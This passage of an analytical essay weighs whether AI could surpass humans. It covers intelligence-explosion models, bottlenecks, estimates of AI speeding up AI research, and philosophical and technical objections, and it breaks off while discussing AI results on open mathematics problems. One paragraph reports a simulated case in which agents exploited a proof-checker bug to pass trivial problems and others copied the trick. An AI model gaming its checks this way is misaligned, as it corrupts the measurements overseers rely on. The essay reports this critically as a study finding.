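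Missing data and slow experiments may matter more in practice. Better reasoning can get more out of the same data, but even an ideal reasoner can't learn more than the data contain. Imprecise measurements, for example, limit how far ahead anybody can forecast a storm. Experiments that nobody can simulate accurately also have to be run, and a drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however intelligent the people or machines running it are.

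Humans can already do some tasks as well as possible. A careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can beat her, and no intelligence can expect to predict fair coin tosses correctly more than half the time. Premise 3 can therefore apply only where there is room to improve on human performance. There was plenty of room in chess and Go, even after experts had studied both for centuries. Nobody knows how much there is in medicine or politics, and Genewein and colleagues accept that their list of limits cannot settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing.

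## Whether AI that improves AI would widen the gap

If each AI helped to build a better successor, a modest lead over humans might soon become an enormous one. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. Good's argument of 1965 is still the best-known case for expecting it to run away:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
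3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Each improvement makes the next one at least as easy.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, but his conclusion depends on the fourth premise, which he never stated. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives an example in which each machine designs a better one, but each improvement is half the size of the one before. If the first machine scores 100 and the second 150, the next two score 175 and 187.5, and the scores keep rising forever without reaching 200.

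Chalmers did state a version of the missing premise, his "proportionality thesis", which holds that whenever intelligence grows, skill at designing intelligent systems grows at least in proportion. As evidence, he pointed out that a fairly small difference in intelligence separated Turing, who designed a computer, from an average person, who would design nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Thorstad is right that one case can't support a claim about what always happens.

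### What decides whether progress speeds up

Suppose AI's ability takes 12 months to double for the first time. Its growth after that depends on how long each doubling takes compared with the last one.

| Each doubling takes | Length of the fifth doubling | Time for five doublings (32-fold) | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times as long as the last | 5 months | 40 months | 54 months |
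| As long as the last | 12 months | 60 months | 120 months |
| 1.25 times as long as the last | 29 months | 98 months | 399 months |

If the first doubling of ability takes 12 months and each later one takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit within 60 months, because 12 + 9.6 + 7.68 + … = 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60. If the ratio is 1.25 instead, ability still grows without limit, but the tenth doubling alone takes more than seven years.

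Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, discusses an equation that covers all three cases:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*

Here *A* is the AI's ability, *k* sets the starting speed, and *r* is how strongly ability feeds back into further progress. Growth is exponential if *r* is 1 and slower than exponential if *r* is lower. If *r* is above 1, *A* reaches infinity at a definite date. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the last, so *r* is about 1.32 if that ratio is 0.8 and about 0.68 if it is 1.25.

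Two effects that economists have long studied largely determine *r*. Researchers duplicate each other's work, so twice as many of them make less than twice the progress, and ideas get harder to find. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling its efficiency lets twice as many AI researchers run, and that twice as many researchers make 1.6 times the progress. If each doubling of efficiency needs 1.28 times as much research as the last, it takes 1.28/1.6, or 0.8, times as long. If it needs twice as much, it takes 2/1.6, or 1.25, times as long. A fairly small difference in how quickly ideas get harder to find can therefore determine whether there is an explosion.

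People may also have to keep doing some of the research. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the response of research capacity to better technology eventually settles at the smaller of two numbers. One is the growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), and the other reflects how quickly the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks. The number of AI researchers could therefore grow very quickly while most of them sat idle until people finished those tasks.

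The starting speed does not determine whether a loop is self-amplifying. If the first doubling took six months instead of 12, every time in the table would halve, but the ratios would stay the same. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) warns that rapid progress does not prove a loop is self-amplifying, and that a loop can be self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate. If companies share improvements, the whole field can also be self-amplifying even when no single company is.

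### Why the growth would not be infinite

Ord isn't sure that anybody working on these models believes ability would really become infinite. He emphasises the "generation time", which is how long developers take to design, train and test a new model before it can help with the next one. Ord proves that, however large each improvement is, ability can reach infinity by a definite date only if the generation time falls towards zero quickly enough.

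With the same ratio of 0.8, if every doubling requires a new model and no model can take less than three months, the first seven doublings take 47 months. Each one after that takes three months, so by month 60 ability has doubled 11 times and is about 2,000 times its starting level. This is still extraordinary growth, but after the seventh doubling it is exponential and no longer accelerates.

According to Ord, some loops in which AI improves AI take seconds, such as an AI rewriting its own harness. Others take months, such as finding a better way to train a model, or decades, such as replacing the technology that prints the most advanced chips. He expects the fast loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes.

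Ability may also have a ceiling. Ord uses the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *kA* − *kA*²/*K*,

where *K* is the ceiling. Far below *K*, growth is almost exponential. At half of *K*, the percentage growth rate has fallen by half, and at *K* growth stops. The ceiling could come from the training data, the type of chip or the type of algorithm, so it could be well below the limits that physics and logic set for any intelligence.

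It is hard to tell from the early part of such a curve where it will flatten. Thorstad's example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In a model published in 1960, the population reached infinity in 2026. The United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would level off at around 11 billion.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence. He doubts that its intelligence would then grow by several orders of magnitude, and thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.

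He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The first fish are easy to catch, and the ones that remain are deeper and shrewder. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Chipmakers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, but the productivity of their research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

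Genewein and colleagues reply that AI researchers are much easier to multiply than human ones. They estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after a little over a year. Thorstad had anticipated this sort of reply, arguing that discoveries get harder to make because of the subject itself, so it makes no difference whether humans or AIs do the research. More researchers also use up the easier discoveries sooner.

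Thorstad's figures show that ideas get harder to find, but whether an explosion happens depends on how much harder each doubling is than the last. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the research needed rose 18-fold, or about 14% with each doubling. In the example above, that increase is small enough for progress to speed up. Drug research looks far worse, and nobody knows which of the two AI research will resemble. Chipmakers also needed increasingly expensive factories, which no number of AI researchers could replace.

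Thorstad's other main objection is that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. By Amdahl's law, if nine-tenths of the steps in a program become instantaneous and the rest stay as slow as before, the program runs only 10 times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

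Anthropic already reports a bottleneck of this kind. Claude now produces code faster than the company's staff can review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. AI could take over the reviewing too, but then the next slowest step would limit progress. An intelligence explosion would continue only as long as AI kept removing such bottlenecks.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence has grown much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear growth in ratings. Ord replies to such claims that a chess rating rises with the logarithm of a player's odds of winning, so the same progress is linear in rating points and exponential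 in odds. This weakens Thorstad's evidence from games, but his opponents can't prove that intelligence is exploding by choosing a convenient scale either.

### Other things that could slow the loop

Genewein and colleagues list seven possible frictions, along with developments that might counter them.

| Friction | What might counter it |
|---|---|
| Developers run out of good training data | Simulations, and data that AI produces by working on problems |
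| Money, energy and chips cannot grow fast enough | Income from AI, and more efficient systems |
| Neural networks of the present kind are not enough | New methods, which weaker AI may help to find |
| Research gets harder | More AI researchers, and better choices of experiment |
| AI can only recombine human concepts | Learning from direct contact with the world, or large groups of AIs |
| Tests cannot measure general ability above human level | AI that helps to write and run the tests |
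| Companies or governments slow AI down on purpose | Commercial and military competition |

They leave open how much each friction matters, but suspect that harder research may be a minor one if AI becomes a useful researcher first.

Testing may be the most serious problem for self-improvement, because a loop that can't tell a better system from a worse one can't tell which changes to keep. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Several agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. An improvement process that relied on this checker would have rewarded the cheating and recorded the results as progress.

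### How strong the loop is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether AI already improves AI research enough to keep progress accelerating without more staff or computing power. It measures AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score.

Their calculation starts from recent trends, in which research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have each roughly tripled every year. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points to a model's ECI score. If those seven points made researchers three times as productive, AI could take the place of the extra staff and chips. For that to happen, research productivity would have to rise by roughly 15% per point.

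The actual gain seems to be smaller than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no convincing evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers, which also relied on self-reports, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2% to 4% per point by the same method.

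The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold. At 2.5-fold, the lowest estimate they cite for frontier models, the threshold would rise to about 18%, all else equal. At tenfold it would drop to between 7% and 8%, below the Anthropic staff's 9%. Their calculation also leaves out a slower loop, in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. They are probably right that AI improving AI is not yet a self-sustaining loop, mainly because the fourfold figure looks inflated, but the margin is too narrow to be reassuring.

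They also think the loop is getting stronger. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than Anthropic's researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the amount of code doesn't measure its quality. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. All these figures come from companies that sell AI. The companies' own tests also show that models usually fail at complex debugging, although they generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem.

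In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts can both be right, because automating research does not by itself make progress accelerate. An AI might build its successor without human help even if each generation takes longer to build than the last.

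The Decoder summarises three scenarios from Anthropic. Progress could stall, AI could multiply what people achieve while they keep choosing the direction, or AI could take over its own development completely. Anthropic places itself in the second scenario and considers a stall unlikely because progress shows no sign of flattening yet. This is a weak reason, since world population also showed little sign of flattening in 1960, and its growth later slowed.

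An acceleration could also be confined to some fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term and expect it mostly where a program can check the answer, as in software, mathematics and games. AI could then pull far ahead of people in these areas while progressing slowly in messier ones. Some gains are limited even in software, since a program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can get at most twice as fast on it.

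### Surpassing humans without a runaway loop

Most of Thorstad's objections concern growth by many orders of magnitude, but premise 3 does not require growth that large. He accepts that harder research may not seriously threaten progress that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. A system that started at human level in every area and stopped improving once its ability had doubled would still end up ahead of people. Without that limit, a system with the slowing ratio of 1.25 would have 32 times its original ability after about eight years.

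Ord considers even a constant speed-up dangerous, although it would not change the shape of the progress curve. He points out that if AI made AI research 10 times faster and the gain stopped there, developers would make a decade of progress every year. The limit in Thorstad's example of a bottleneck is also 10 times, so a bottleneck that prevents an explosion could still allow a decade of progress each year.

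Groups of AIs might outperform human organisations even if the individual systems stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues consider what would happen if AI levelled off near human ability while computing power kept growing. They cite a rough estimate that the number of AI instances people can run could grow 25-fold a year. At that rate, 1,000 human-level AIs would become more than 15 million in three years. The copies could divide up a problem as a company does, and share what they learned far faster than employees can. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether such groups could do most research and development or only a fairly narrow set of tasks.

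## Arguments that machines cannot or will not surpass humans

Thorstad doubts only that AI would quickly become far more intelligent than people. Other critics think machines will never surpass people, or at least not with today's methods. Some deny that machines can perform as well as people, while others deny only that machines understand what they are doing. Premise 3 is about performance, so whether machines understand is a separate question.

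### Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas published "Minds, Machines and Gödel". *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (Against Professional Philosophy, 2025), which defends his argument, summarises it as the claim that human mathematical insight goes beyond any possible mechanical system.

Lucas relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules that a computer could apply. For any such system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence of arithmetic, G, that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its opposite, it cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.

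1. A machine that produces mathematical truths is equivalent to some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, the machine cannot prove the system's sentence G.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician is not that machine, and the same goes for any other machine.

The flaw is in step 3. The mathematician can see that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true, but the system can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that the system is consistent. If the system is supposed to describe her own reasoning, she has to know that she is consistent, which nobody knows of any person. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on axioms that seemed obvious to him, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to point out that they led to a contradiction. Hilary Putnam made the same objection about consistency in 1960, against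 an earlier version of the argument.

Lucas answered that people are fallible rather than inconsistent, because they withdraw a claim when they notice a contradiction. But a machine could do the same. The physicist Roger Penrose later limited the argument to what mathematicians can establish beyond doubt, and concluded that the brain must use physics that no computer can simulate. Guerzhoy (2026) points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that this leaves open the possibility that thinking is a computation of some other kind. Penrose's argument also assumes that what mathematicians find beyond doubt is free of contradictions, yet Frege had few doubts about his axioms, which turned out to contradict each other.

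Lucas and Penrose argue that machines cannot match humans at certain tasks, but the class of tasks is narrow. A language model produces guesses and mistakes and corrects only some of the mistakes, so its statements don't come from a consistent system, and Gödel's theorem doesn't limit which truths it can arrive at. Even if Lucas were right, a machine that couldn't identify its own Gödel sentence as true could still beat people at medicine, engineering and most of mathematics.

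### The Chinese room and embodied skill

John Searle's Chinese room argument, from 1980, holds that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He follows the rules to match the characters by shape and passes back others, and his answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program does nothing he doesn't do, so running it wouldn't make the computer understand Chinese either.

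The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head and still understand nothing. Philosophers continue to disagree about this, but premise 3 can be assessed without settling the dispute, because Searle grants that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If the room gave better legal advice than any lawyer, its clients would benefit whether or not anything in it understood the law. The argument would imply a limit on performance only if a program without understanding must eventually give worse answers, and Searle did not try to show that.

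Hubert Dreyfus denied that computers could perform as intelligently as humans. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that AI researchers were wrong to treat intelligence as applying rules to facts. On his view, an experienced driver slows down on a wet bend because it feels wrong, not because she looks up a rule, and that feeling depends on having a body and years of practice. Anyone who tried to write her skill down as rules would need more rules about when each rule applies, and then rules about those.

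Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his day, although one of them, Mac Hack, beat him at chess in 1967. The best reply to his argument is that developers no longer write a model's abilities down as rules. Models learn from many examples, which is much closer to how he thought people acquire skills. He and his brother Stuart recognised this in 1988 and took neural networks more seriously than rule-based programs, but they doubted that a network could generalise as people do without a human body and human needs. This is a stronger reason to doubt software trained only on text than to doubt machines in general, since engineers can give a robot a body.

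### Whether human-like behaviour is too hard to learn

Unlike Dreyfus, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer a mathematical proof. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build human-like AI by machine learning. Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution *D*, each of which pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. The task is to find a program *A*, no longer than a given limit, for which

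Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ contains the ones that a person might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the situation's description. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. This requirement is very weak. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and a person might show any of 10 in a situation, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and *A* only has to succeed slightly more often. Ingenia also doesn't have to find such a program every time.

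Most of the other assumptions also favour Ingenia. The theorem assumes that thinking is a form of computation, that the data contain no errors, that a suitable program exists, and that Ingenia may use any learning method anyone ever invents. According to the theorem, the problem is still intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve it grows faster than any power of *n*. Like most results of this kind, the theorem depends on the unproven assumption, accepted by nearly all computer scientists, that a large family of hard problems has no fast solution.

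The proof works by contradiction.

1. Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method, *M*.
2. Now consider a different problem. Somebody supplies examples that each pair a string of bits with one further bit, and promises that either a short program can predict the further bit perfectly or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to tell which.
3. Give these examples to *M*, as if the strings were situations and the further bits were behaviours. Test the resulting program on new examples, and repeat the whole procedure several times.
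4. If the best program beats chance, the bit is predictable. If not, it isn't.
5. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this second problem is intractable, so *M* cannot exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to step 3. *M* was supposed to learn human behaviour, but the strings of bits need not be related to it. They might come from a cryptographic function designed to hide every pattern. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on such strings, so its failure would prove nothing about human behaviour. For the proof to work, *M* has to learn any data that a fast program could generate. The theorem then means that some patterns are unlearnable, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

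Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out tasks machines can already do. If "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, the same steps would show that no machine can learn to label the photographs, which machines have done since 2012. They would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Human behaviour is highly structured (people's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess), and a learning method whose built-in assumptions suit that structure can do far better than a blind search.

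Defenders of the theorem could reply that people can carry out algorithms, perhaps including ones that scramble data, so human behaviour does contain unlearnable patterns. Guerzhoy answers that people need pen and paper to do this, and that the problem may become much easier if the data includes their working. He does not claim to have proved that human-like AI is learnable. His objection seems decisive against the proof, but van Rooij's conclusion could still be true for another reason.

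Even a sound version of the theorem would weaken premise 3 less than it seems to, because the theorem is about resembling people, and a machine can beat people without resembling them. AlphaZero, for example, was trained without human games, so it did not have to solve Ingenia's problem for chess.

### Systems that mathematics cannot model

The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith also claim that human-level AI is impossible for mathematical reasons. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that AGI would have to emulate human dialogue, which computers cannot do because no mathematical model can capture it. They make the argument about human intelligence as a whole in the second edition of their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025). In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) sets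 out the premises of their argument, which depends mainly on three of them.

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to write software that emulates the brain.
3. Mathematics cannot model a complex system well enough to predict what it will do.

They use "complex system" to mean one that evolves, depends on its context, and constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings. The latest defence of the third premise, in Landgrebe and Smith's *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), relies on ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once.

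Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The players' average holdings grow by 5% a round, since the average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's money by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. If players start with $100, after 100 rounds they have about $13,150 on average, because a few of them win enormous sums, while the typical player has 52 cents. Landgrebe and Smith caution that this gamble is far easier to model than a real complex system. They argue that a learning program assumes the future will resemble its training data, but human life keeps changing, so excellent results in training do not guarantee good results later.

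This describes a real weakness of machine learning, but people share it, since they too can learn only from the past and get no guarantee. A woman starting work in a foreign country makes mistakes for a few months and then copes. Since she can manage without a guarantee, the lack of one doesn't by itself show that a machine never will.

Rapaport has two further replies. The first is that Landgrebe and Smith show only that complex systems don't fit any *known* type of mathematical model. Smith comes close to conceding this in University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), where he predicts that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. He thinks such a revolution is unlikely, but it remains possible. The second reply is that AI doesn't need perfect predictions. Landgrebe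 and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but most passengers would accept cars that have fewer serious accidents than human drivers do.

Rapaport also doubts the second premise, and this reply matters most for premise 3. A machine can match or exceed a brain's results by a different process. Landgrebe and Smith point out that nobody can simulate a brain exactly, because that would require measuring the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles, but machines became able to win at chess without such a simulation of a grandmaster's brain.

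The computer scientist Edward Ashford Lee makes a more cautious argument in *Plato and the Nerd* (2017). He considers it very unlikely that all natural processes fit today's notion of digital computation. If the brain uses processes that do not, it may do things that no digital computer can. Lee admits on the book's website that nobody can settle whether human thinking uses such processes. If it does, engineers could presumably build machines that use them too, so his argument applies to digital computers rather than to all machines. He mentions a second disadvantage of computers, that evolution produces better designs than any programmer, but calls it "probably temporary" because software evolves as well.

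### Whether a model can exceed the people it learned from

Language models learn from what people have written, which is a reason to suspect that they can't know more than people do. *Future of AI*, a chapter of Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, compares a trained model to a static "interpolative database" that handles patterns close to its training data well but adapts poorly to anything else.

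Landgrebe and Smith explain high benchmark scores similarly, arguing that models do well because the training data contain much of what is on the test. One of their examples, SWE-bench Verified, supports this. OpenAI stopped using this set of real programming problems in February 2026 after finding that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith also cite OpenAI's finding that 59.4% of 138 problems it audited had serious flaws, but this partly counts against their argument, because some of the flawed tests rejected correct answers, which makes a model look worse than it is.

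A model trained only to predict what people do can somewhat outperform the people it learned from. Suppose three doctors each diagnose a disease correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority will be right about 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so a model that has learned to give the most common answer will be right more often than any of the three. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues found this effect in chess, where a model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 played at about 1500. The effect disappears when everyone makes the same mistake, so it can't take a model far beyond the best human knowledge.

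When a program checks a model's answers during reinforcement learning or search, it supplies information that was in neither the model nor the human text it was trained on. Genewein and colleagues cite FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems in which a language model writes many variants of a program, a scorer runs them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. These systems have found previously unknown mathematical constructions and algorithms. Genewein and colleagues also cite evidence that without a checker, models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output stop improving and may get worse.

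Researchers disagreed in 2025 about how much reinforcement learning adds to a language model. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but with hundreds of attempts the original models solved at least as many problems. Training therefore seemed to make models better at finding answers they could already reach. A few weeks later, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported that much longer training let a model solve some puzzles that the original had failed in every attempt. Both results may well be right, since the amount of training could explain the difference.

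The clearest evidence against a ceiling would be a machine correctly answering a question that no human had answered, because it could not have copied the solution. By 2026 there were several candidates. Genewein and colleagues' list includes a proof about the equations of fluid flow and a formal, computer-checked proof of a conjecture about quantum computing. The Riemann hypothesis proof announced in November would be another. Even one such result is hard to reconcile with a strict ceiling. These results don't refute the more modest claim that models adapt poorly to unfamiliar situations, because a mathematical problem comes with a precise statement and a reliable way to check the answer.

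### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually surpass people, but he denies that language models will do so. He argues that these models lack a world model, an internal model that predicts the consequences of actions.

One of his reasons is the amount of information in text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If her eyes send her brain two million bytes a second, she has taken in

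16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes,

which is about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. People would need hundreds of thousands of years to read that text, yet it contains little of what she has learned about cups, stairs and gravity, because hardly anyone writes such things down.

His other main reason is that small errors accumulate. If every token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of staying on course.

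The second reason has become less convincing over time. It assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, but agents regularly read an error message and try something else. METR's repeated runs are also evidence against it, as they were against Ord's constant risk of failure.

LeCun's first reason is better, although text may teach more about the world than he allows. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could read the position of the pieces from the numbers inside the model, and when they changed those numbers, the model's predicted moves changed to match. A model can evidently form a world model of a board game from lists of moves. Guerzhoy reads LeCun's argument as a claim about whether a network can learn a model of the physical world from text, since a large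 enough network could represent one.

LeCun's own proposal is to train systems on video and other sensory data. An encoder *E* turns what a camera sees into a short summary, and a predictor *P* learns to forecast the next summary by reducing

‖*P*(*E*(*x*), *a*) − *E*(*y*)‖²,

where *x* is the scene now, *a* is an action and *y* is the scene afterwards. If someone pushes a glass off a table, the system should predict that it will fall and break, without wasting effort on where each splinter will land. To choose an action, it imagines the results of several and picks the one that comes closest to its goal. After leaving Meta, LeCun founded a company that works on this approach.

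The success of language models in software and mathematics is evidence that they aren't a dead end in general, but it doesn't address LeCun's argument about the physical world. A system trained mainly on text that learned new physical skills about as quickly as people do would answer that argument. LeCun was demanding this kind of evidence when he remarked to Musk about teenagers learning to drive.

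### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues discuss a related objection by their co-author Alexander Lerchner. He hypothesizes that systems that learn mainly from human thought may be unable to go beyond existing human concepts. They can recombine these concepts faster than people can, but someone first had to extract ideas such as force from raw experience, and Lerchner believes that only a being that has experiences can do this. Like many arguments about understanding, his argument starts from consciousness, but it concludes that there may be a limit on what these systems can do.

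The supporting thought experiment is to train a modern model on as much text as today, but with only the science known before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that such a model would arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation. In a 2025 experiment that also supports the argument, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' positions accurately. When they then adapted it to predict the forces between the bodies, the law of gravity implied by its answers made no sense and differed from one sample to the next, which suggests that it had learned to predict orbits without learning the law that explains them.

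The thought experiment is unfair in one respect, because no single person with a library of pre-Newtonian books would have arrived at general relativity either. People needed more than two centuries after Newton to develop it, along with telescopes, precise clocks and many failed theories. A fair test would also let the machine build instruments and run experiments.

Some evidence also suggests that machines can form new concepts. Lisa Schut and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had extracted chess ideas from AlphaZero that didn't appear in human games and taught them to four grandmasters, who then did better on positions that called for those ideas. Lerchner could answer that AlphaZero was given the symbols of chess, so it never had to work out from raw experience what a bishop is. A system would provide clear evidence against the barrier if it took unlabelled measurements and produced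 a useful scientific concept that nobody had thought of. None of the results that Genewein and colleagues list does this, since even the new proofs start from concepts and questions that people supplied.

Genewein and colleagues leave open whether the barrier is real. They suspect that models currently improve so quickly because they are mastering knowledge that people have already defined and can verify. If so, progress could slow once models have mastered it. Learning through interaction with the world might remove the barrier, but a new physical concept must pass experimental tests, so such a system would improve only at the speed of laboratory science.

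### What each objection would rule out

Guerzhoy sorts sceptical arguments by whether they claim that human-level language is impossible to compute, too slow to compute, impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data, too much for a network to represent, or not a matter of computation. He finds that a surprising number of them are claims about learning, even when they sound broader. A similar question for premise 3 is which machines would not surpass people if a given objection were correct.

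| Objection | What it denies | What it would bar |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Penrose | Performance on certain mathematical truths | All computers of the present kind |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Performance | All computers, unless mathematics changes radically |
| Edward Lee | Possibly performance | Digital computers, if thinking uses non-digital processes |
| van Rooij and colleagues | Resemblance to people | Learning human-like behaviour from examples |
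| Dreyfus | Performance | Rule-based programs, and perhaps machines without bodies |
| Human-data ceiling | Performance | Models trained only to predict human text |
| LeCun | Performance in the physical world | Language models |
| Abstraction barrier | Forming new concepts | Models that learn mainly from human concepts |
| Searle | Understanding | Nothing that premise 3 requires |

The arguments that no computer could surpass humans are the weakest, because each depends on an unproven assumption, such as that human reasoning is consistent or that a machine must copy the brain. The objections to current methods rest on better evidence, and the hardest to dismiss are LeCun's argument about physical skill and the abstraction barrier. But neither would apply to a machine that had a body or instruments, ran its own experiments and learned from the results, although such a machine might take much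 longer to build than a better language model.

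## What AI has done in mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to look for evidence that AI has gone beyond human knowledge, because mathematicians keep lists of unsolved problems, and very able people have spent years on some of them.

Mathematics is a narrow test of AI because proofs are unusually easy to check, and finding them doesn't require a laboratory or other people's cooperation. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence of what AI can do in fields such as medicine or politics.

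### From test questions to open problems

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems from the research institute Epoch AI. The best AI score was about 5% when Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because in June Epoch had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43. The people who wrote the problems already knew the answers, so a perfect score shows only that a machine can match them.

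Open problems are a harder test. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. According to Understanding AI, this was the first somewhat famous problem to be resolved this way. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can form at most five such pairs, when they are the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*.

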